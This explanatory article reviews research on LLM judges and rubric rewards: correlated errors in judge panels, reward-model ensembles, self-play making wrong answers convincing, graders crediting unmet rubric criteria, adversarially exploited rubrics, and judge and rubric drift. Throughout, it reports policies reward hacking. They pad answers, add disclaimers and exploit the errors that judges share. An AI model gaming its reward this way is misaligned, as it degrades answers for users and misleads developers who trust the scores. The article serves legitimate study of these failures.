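Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. Eighteen would be worth 2.4, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of questions. On two other sets of reasoning questions, the best single judge beat the panel, by 6.5 points on one and 2.5 on the other. (Of course, a developer needs trusted labels to know which judge is best.)

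Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, since judges from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy, and even methods that used the correct labels to weight the judges either barely helped or gave unstable results.

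Some of the errors Kohli counted may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench. Newer models may share fewer errors. However, these were all fixed tests, and training a policy against a panel would reward answers that exploit the errors its members share.

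### What earlier experiments with ensembles found

The first results with panels of reward models, usually called ensembles, were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried combining the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

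Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, although only one model rates it highly. The second answer ranks higher if we take the lowest score, 2.5 to 2. It also ranks higher if we subtract half the variance from the mean, because the first answer's score falls from 3 to 1 and the second's stays at 2.5.

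In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with either of the two cautious rules, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the plain mean of the judges' scores did lead to overoptimisation with those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. But the reference judge was another reward model, with 7 billion parameters, and the five training judges had learned from its labels, so any feature it overrated would have counted as quality.

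Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got more mixed results. They compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, when a model learns from preferences, with ensembles that also differed in the seed for pretraining, when a model first learns language from a large body of text. Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more about unusual answers, which made them more useful together. In one best-of-n test, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to the scores of the larger reference reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining.

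Even the more varied ensembles had shared biases that a policy could exploit. During reinforcement learning, the share of a chatbot's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summarisation models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy began to write short summaries that left out numbers. No rule for combining scores can help in such cases. If all five reward models give a poor answer a score of 7, the mean and lowest scores are both 7 and the variance is zero.

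*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for averaged scores. As a developer adds reward models drawn from the same source, the policy approaches the one that their long-run average score would produce, and the difference shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models. That policy is the best the chosen KL penalty allows if the average is accurate, but if the models share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to the one that best satisfies the biased score.

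### A panel against trained errors

Zhou tested how often a panel of three judges accepts wrong answers that self-play has made more convincing. The panel consisted of Qwen3-4B, which had been the judge during training, and two judges from other developers. A wrong answer passed only if all three accepted it. The table gives the share of wrong answers accepted in one run. Only the policy's answers differ between the two columns.

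| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if their errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and the average over three runs was 65%. Correlation between the judges' errors explains only part of this. Even if their errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47% after self-play, because each judge on its own had come to accept so many wrong answers. Training against Qwen3-4B alone had produced wrong answers that the other two judges also accepted. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 77% of them.

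Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73% and didn't change accuracy. Qwen3-14B, a judge that wasn't used in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. To satisfy three judges at once, the policy had to find errors that are more generally convincing.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge was the same model and could still see the policy's answer.

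Under the first instruction, the judge could read a plausible solution and agree with it. Under the second, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge works independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The actual rate should be lower, because two solvers who both go wrong often reach different answers. The 71.9% rate under the first instruction is about ten times the 7% limit, so the policy's answer must have been influencing the judge.

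The method also worked as a reward when Zhou hid the policy's answer from the judge until the judge had solved the problem itself. Over three runs of self-play, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the gaming, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same.

Hiding the policy's answer while the judge writes its own is probably safer than just telling the judge to write its own first. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is also told to write its own answer before judging. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the answer it wrote followed the invented requirements in the policy's output and reproduced the policy's code. Zhou did not train a policy against the version of the judge that can see the policy's answer while writing its own.

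The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. When Zhou used the method to choose among 16 programs, the gap between pass rate and true quality fell from 0.38 to 0.23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Even a capable judge offers little protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the policy.

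The strictest limit is that the two answers must be easy to match. A program can check whether two numbers are equal, but not whether two pieces of advice about leftover antibiotics are equally good. A judge could write its own advice first, but comparing it with the policy's advice would again require a learned judgement, which the policy could learn to exploit.

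## Do written rubrics make a judge harder to game?

When software can't compare two answers, a developer can use a rubric to break the judgement into smaller questions. It is hard to say whether advice about leftover antibiotics deserves a 7 or an 8, but fairly easy to say whether it names the symptoms that call for a doctor. Rubrics help graders judge more accurately, and models trained with rubrics have done better than models trained on a single overall mark. But a policy can still raise its score without improving, either because the grader gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet or because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

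### From criteria to a reward

In training, an answer's rubric score becomes its reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the rubric for the antibiotics question has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises against taking the leftover antibiotics | 5 |
| Names symptoms that call for a doctor | 3 |
| Suggests a way to relieve the pain | 2 |

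An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An answer that meets the second and third criteria scores 0.5, even though it never tells the patient not to take the pills.

Some criteria concern mistakes, such as recommending a dose, and Gunjal and colleagues word these so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. They also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better than the weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes many other variants, including rubrics that change during training.

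Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, but training needs rubrics for thousands of prompts, so language models write most of them. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write each rubric using a reference answer to the question.

### What rubrics improve

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Compared with a grader that simply marked each answer from 1 to 10, their best rubric method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but in some ways more convincing, because those questions have known answers. HealthBench answers are scored against a rubric, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and testing.

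The criteria have to suit the question. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
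| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone brought most of the improvement, so the rubric format accounts for only part of it. Rubrics seem to help weaker graders most. When Gunjal and colleagues compared graders of different sizes, the smallest, Qwen-7B, produced the worst policy without rubrics but nearly matched the larger graders with them.

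Puzzlingly, the score was 37.2% with or without the criteria about mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a language model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

### When the grader credits what isn't there

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, later studied how policies exploit these rewards in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science prompts, once in each field with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They checked the results with a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both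 fields.

The grader and the panel used the same rubrics on the same answers, so any difference between their scores came from the grading. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the grader had rejected at the previous check and now credited. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

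If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 200, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 78, the rate is 39%.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the panel judged the answers had not met. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

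The two-thirds false rate applies only to the latest credits, not to the whole reward. Late in training, some of these credits are probably for borderline criteria on which the grader's verdict changes from one check to the next. The policy did improve. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

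The remaining disagreement under the strong grader is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, gpt-oss-120b scored about 80 and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and about 75 in science. Since gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, it may have been right about some of the criteria that the panel rejected.

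### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 incorrect credits in one sentence, then grouped the explanations. They found three kinds of error that were about equally common.

In 36% of cases, the grader passed an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require an answer to advise against taking the antibiotics and to suggest returning them to a pharmacy, and the grader might pass an answer that never mentions the pharmacy.

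In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied. For example, a criterion might require the answer to explain that viruses cause most sore throats. "Antibiotics probably won't help" is consistent with that explanation but doesn't give it.

The other 29% were imprecise matches, in which the grader accepted a related statement in place of the required one. For example, "see a doctor if you feel worse" is related to "trouble breathing needs emergency care", but a patient with trouble breathing who reads only the first might wait until morning to get help.

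A policy can benefit from all three errors by briefly mentioning many relevant subjects. Their proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues had already instructed the graders to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so stricter instructions may not help much. Putting only one requirement in each criterion should prevent the first kind of error, but not the other two.

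### A signal for when to stop

The exploitation rate is expensive to measure because three leading models have to check every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric in front of it:

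gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap of zero would mean that the policy is just as likely to write such answers when it can't see the rubric.

The signal works because even before training, the model can follow a rubric that it can see. The panel scored its medical answers 0.75 when the rubric was in the model's prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training is meant to teach the model to follow the rubric without seeing it, and the gap measures how much of this it has learned.

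In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped improving partway through training, but the grader's own score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop.

Stopping at the right time had a modest benefit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical policies of three sizes with the weak grader. On the panel's scores, the checkpoint where the gap was smallest was at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest training reward was between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best. They ran each set-up only once, so it isn't clear how much these figures would vary.

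The gap can't detect anything the rubric omits. It shows how close the policy has come to writing the answers it would write if given the rubric, whether or not those answers are good. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but the panel rated the resulting model worse when judging without the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

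Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare that model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
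| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Grading errors can't easily explain this, because the panel itself preferred the trained model when it applied the rubric. The likelier explanation is that the rubrics reward answers for what they include and rarely penalise anything else. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, criteria about things to include carried 90.2% of the weight, while those about being accurate or avoiding something carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead.

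The three-criterion rubric has the same weakness. A long answer could meet all three criteria and score 1.0 while also claiming that two days of pills will cure any bacterial infection. A short, accurate answer that omits pain relief scores 0.8.

The policy changed as this explanation predicts. By weight, the share it met of criteria that reward including something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of accuracy and avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

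Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more of the include-this criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of false claims was unrelated to the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mostly because it made more claims.

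All this evidence is correlational. Answer length, the number of criteria met and the number of false claims all rose during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the rubrics would remove the decline. The size of the decline also depends on the prompts. On HealthBench's conversations, the same trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original's.

The imbalance might also explain the puzzling result in Gunjal and colleagues' work. Even HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to things an answer should include, so its scores may barely reflect the harm when a developer removes the criteria about mistakes.

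### Changing the reward to test the explanation

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the missing experiment with the same base model and collection of medical rubrics. After training on the ordinary rubric reward, the model beat the original in only 3.1% of comparisons when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric.

Adding the missing criteria barely helped. The win rate was 4.3% when every rubric included two more general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against false content. Giving more weight to the existing criteria about things to avoid raised it to 8.5%. Perhaps the problem is that a yes-or-no criterion doesn't reward partial improvement. If one unnecessary sentence is enough to fail a long answer, removing ten others earns nothing.

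Ryu and colleagues therefore scored every sentence. A sentence counts as good if it is factually correct and does enough to help the answer meet some criterion. When several sentences serve the same criterion they share the credit for it, so repetition doesn't pay. Precision is the share of sentences that are good, and recall is the ordinary rubric score. The reward, which they call FORK, combines the two:

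reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A padded answer with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.33, while a shorter one with a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.8 gets 0.75. The model trained with this reward beat the original in 68.0% of comparisons. Its answers averaged about 3,500 characters, compared with 9,200 under the ordinary reward, and met nearly as much of the rubric (32.5% compared with 35.7%).

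This is much better evidence than the correlations were that unpenalised content causes the decline. But the elaborate scoring may not be essential. Ryu and colleagues also tried a reward in which the grader decided whether the new answer was better overall than the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. The model trained with this reward won 65.4% of comparisons, although it met less of the rubric (27.5%).

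*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. When points are summed, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones, which is how an answer could score 0.5 without telling the patient to leave the antibiotics alone. If the first two criteria in that example formed a group worth 8 points, and an answer had to meet both to earn any of those points, the same answer would score only 0.2.

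The experiment used Qwen3-4B and two sets of HealthBench criteria. One is the detailed list for each conversation, which resembles the training rubrics. The other is a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training, about whether the answer gets the main decision right. Higher scores are better on both:

| Model | Detailed criteria | Physicians' agreed criteria |
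|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model replied to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in long text.

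Grouping the criteria, without changing a word of them, recovered about a third of the loss, and giving one mark for the whole list recovered slightly more. Shorter answers alone recovered almost nothing, so length isn't the whole problem. But every trained model in the table remained well below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. Adding up the criteria therefore explains only part of the damage, and omissions could explain much of the rest. (*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries another change to the reward, which is to score each answer on a random part of its rubric.)

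### Are the rubric-free judges right?

The case against these rubrics depends heavily on judges that see no rubric, which have their own biases. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, accurate one. The judges also had to rate conciseness separately before giving an overall rating. The factual correctness rating depended on the number of errors, so a longer answer would lose marks even if it had no more errors per sentence. These instructions are reasonable for judging medical advice, but they work against the kind of answer that rubric training tends to produce.

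Changing a judge's instructions can reverse its verdict. Ryu and colleagues trained two models on variants of their reward in which a language model wrote precision criteria for each question. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, these models beat the original in 20.7% and 14.3% of comparisons. Under another set of instructions, they won 88.6% and 65.2%. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how the model trained on the ordinary rubric reward did under the second set, so its 3.1% win rate may also depend on the wording of the instructions.

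Judges can disagree just as much with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how often two judges, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model to one trained on the ordinary weighted sum:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

There are also reasons to trust the judges on medicine. LLM graders are often biased towards long answers, and that bias would have hidden the decline. The three judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel came from different companies, and all preferred the original model. Grading against the physicians' agreed criteria gave the same result and depended less on a judge's preferences, though an LLM still applied the criteria.

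The decline in medicine therefore looks real, even if its size depends on the instructions. In science the evidence conflicts, and in writing the rubrics appear to have helped. None of these experiments had doctors compare the two models' medical answers, which would be the most direct test.

### Does the grader follow the criterion?

Rubrics can help only if the grader's verdict depends on what the criterion says. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. For 1,000 HealthBench conversations, they had the small model Mistral-7B rewrite a criterion to mean the opposite and left the answer unchanged. They expected the verdict to flip every time. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama.

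These figures probably make the judge look worse than it is, because a correct verdict doesn't always flip when the criterion is negated. If the criterion "recommends ibuprofen" becomes "recommends against ibuprofen", an answer that never mentions ibuprofen fails both.

A second test largely avoids this problem. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The researchers checked the answers for quality. Some may still have failed to meet or violate the criterion as instructed, but it is unlikely that most did.

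Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the judge, because some criteria are harder to meet and a good judge would fail more answers on them.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small, old model, so the results are little evidence of how a grader like gpt-oss-120b would behave. But they matter to developers who choose a cheap grader because training requires so many verdicts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of graders, Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel on only 62% of medical criteria, and nearly all its errors were false passes, so a policy trained against it would have many errors to exploit.

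### When the rubric rewards a wrong answer

A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such criteria using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, so an honest reply has to say so. One question asks for a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence gives no such probability and includes no trials of whether the drug prevents infection.

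Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this question that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, reasoning that no trials meant no chance of prevention. An answer that stated 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no basis for a figure scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested whether rubrics written by eleven language models could be gamed. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest answer. Claude Opus 5 then checked its own answer against a prepared list of what the evidence did and didn't support. A rubric counted as exploited if that answer made unsupported claims and still scored at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 questions, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% to 26%, depending on which model had written them.

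On 45 difficult questions, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. High rates were expected, because Qin and colleagues chose questions on which at least two of three rubric-writing models had already failed. With rubrics based on the prepared lists, there were no failures on any of the 45. A sound rubric was therefore possible for these questions, at least against this attacker, but its writer had to know in advance what the evidence supported.

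General advice to the rubric writer was less effective. Qin and colleagues told three models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence. On the difficult questions, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the fall for Sonnet 5 was hard to attribute to chance, and even that result is doubtful because they made three comparisons.

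This attacker could read the rubric, but a policy in training can't, so the rates measure how many rubrics have an exploitable flaw, not how many such flaws a policy would discover. The rates also depend on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and grades fixed and changed only the model that looked for unsupported claims. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol.

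## How do rubrics and grading standards drift?

A rubric that works well at first can stop working even if nobody edits it. Suppose a developer grades advice about leftover antibiotics partly on whether it "explains the risks clearly". The physicians who wrote that criterion may change their minds about what counts as clear after reading some answers. The policy may learn to meet the criterion every time, so that it no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The developer may switch to a judge that applies the same words more strictly, or may reword the criterion and change more than intended. People call all four changes drift, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

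### People revise their criteria as they read

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's own standards. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several possible checks for each one, either as code or as instructions for an LLM grader. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those marks.

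Nine industry practitioners tried the tool, nearly all on a task in which a language model picked out the names in 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass an output if most of its entries were proper nouns.

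Participants could also share a criterion but interpret it differently. All of them had a criterion against hashtags, but for a tweet containing #Nike, one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them a check that looked for the symbol, which matched only the second participant's grades. More grading wouldn't have helped the first participant, because every check EvalGen had written for the criterion had the same flaw.

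Similarly, a physician might at first want an answer to list every important side effect of the antibiotic. After reading twenty answers that each list fifteen, the physician might decide that a clear explanation names the two or three that matter most to this patient. That rule would have been hard to write beforehand, because the problem only became visible in the answers. Shankar and colleagues conclude that some criteria depend on the outputs and can't be fixed in advance. They also doubt that more time would settle these criteria, since a new model or prompt brings new kinds of output. They compare this to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive.

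The evidence for that last point is thin. The sessions lasted about an hour, only three participants went back to revise their criteria, and the study didn't follow anyone using the checks in a real product. But the drift it observed is enough to cause trouble for anyone collecting trusted labels. One participant marked outputs as bad without believing they were, just to be consistent with earlier marks. Labels gathered this way can mix two standards or preserve one that the labeller has abandoned.

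In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied the change more systematically. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services each wrote criteria for three prompts, then revised them after reading three outputs for each prompt. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an output was understandable before reading, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards. The teachers averaged 0.2 both times. Some experts may therefore think to require clarity only when they see an output that lacks it.

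Reading outputs can also make criteria worse. People wrote criteria that described what the outputs already did, such as using bulleted lists. They also added criteria in response to errors, and one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an output recommended it. Five language models given the same task added criteria that described the outputs, but none about missing or incorrect content. These models were from 2023 and 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer ones may do better. Szymanski and colleagues warn that the outputs' mistakes can pass criteria based on what the outputs already do. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, then review the outputs if there is enough money and time.

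### A fixed rubric goes stale

Even if the physicians never change their minds, training changes the answers their criterion is applied to. Shan and Shao call it semantic drift when a criterion's meaning in practice changes while its text stays the same. They give three causes: the policy writes different answers, the policy learns to satisfy the wording but not the intention behind it, or the developer updates the judge during training.

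Early in training, perhaps only half the answers mention any risk, so the criterion "explains the risks clearly" mainly separates answers that mention risks from answers that don't. Once every answer has a paragraph about risks, the criterion needs to separate clear paragraphs from confusing ones, and a grader that passes any mention of risk will pass every answer. Shan and Shao describe semantic drift as their own synthesis of earlier work, not as an established finding.

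It is easier to show that a criterion can stop affecting training. In GRPO, a criterion matters only if some answers to a prompt pass it and others fail. If a share p of the answers pass, the variance of the pass-or-fail marks is

p × (1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail score is 0.25 when half the answers pass, about 0.05 when 95% pass, and zero when all of them pass or all of them fail. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes both extremes: a fixed rubric can be too strict for a weak policy early in training and too easy for the improved policy later.

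*RARE* (2026) trained models to write scripts and recorded when all eight scripts for a prompt first got full marks on each original criterion. The share of criteria that had reached this point rose faster later in training. This share can never fall, because it includes any criterion that all eight scripts happened to meet once.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained the same saved copies of a model for 20 more steps with either the original rubric or a revised one. Models trained with the revised rubric scored higher on fixed measures of quality, by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20.

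*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) reports a similar problem when a rubric is used to improve an AI agent's harness, the software that supplies the agent's instructions and tools. As the harness changed, a fixed rubric covered fewer of the agent's current failures, while an updated rubric still covered most of them. With the fixed rubric, the agent could still improve on the development tasks, but the improvements carried over less well to new tasks.

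### A new judge applies the same words differently

A developer may keep the rubric word for word but replace the judge, perhaps because its provider has released a new version. The old judge might accept "these pills can have side effects" as a clear explanation of the risks, while the new one might require the answer to mention allergic reactions. The pass rate would then fall even though the answers had not changed.

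In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested two series of judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They compared each judge with the next in its series on the same labelled pairs of answers, using a test that counts only the pairs where one judge was right and the other wrong. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up, where accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No new MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

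Similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable, however. If a new judge corrects eight of the old judge's errors in every 100 verdicts and makes eight new ones, its accuracy is the same but 16 verdicts have changed. If most of the new errors favour one system's style, that system will move up the rankings. Judges can also differ in their biases. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts on LLMBar, and the latest MiniMax release changed 14.7%.

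The software that reads a judge's verdicts can also affect its measured accuracy. In an experiment where pairs of judges debated their verdicts, the program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Some pairs became about 30 percentage points more accurate after debating. But Yang and colleagues hadn't saved the judges' full responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from this rule.

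A judge can also become outdated while a developer is still using it, because the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to difficult mathematics problems. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. In all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods, judges trained on the older answers were less accurate on the newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

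That drop alone doesn't show that the judges were out of date, because newer models' answers might simply be harder to judge. Training a judge on newer answers helps separate the two explanations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one of the training methods, as differences in percentage points from the top-left cell:

| | Grading older answers | Grading newer answers |
|---|---|---|
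| Judge trained on older answers | 0 | −5.5 |
| Judge trained on newer answers | +0.2 | +1.5 |

The judge trained on newer answers did slightly better on them than on older answers, so the newer answers were not harder for every judge. The first judge was less accurate on them because it had been trained on a different kind of answer. Across all nine combinations, training on newer answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older answers, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1, so replacing the judge usually caused little or no loss of accuracy on them.

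For two of the three base models, continuing to train the old judge on newer answers worked nearly as well as training a new judge. But nearly all the judges were less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on questions they had not seen in training, so new questions, and not only new answers, can make a judge out of date. All these questions had checkable answers, and it is unclear whether a judge of medical advice would go out of date at a similar rate.

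### Updating the rubric during training

A stale rubric needs new criteria, but editing it is also risky. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that an edited rubric can pass a benchmark check and still shift a judge's preferences on other kinds of prompts. If a developer rewords the criterion "explains the risks clearly" and tests the new wording only on everyday health questions, they don't know how it will affect grades for advice about cancer treatment.

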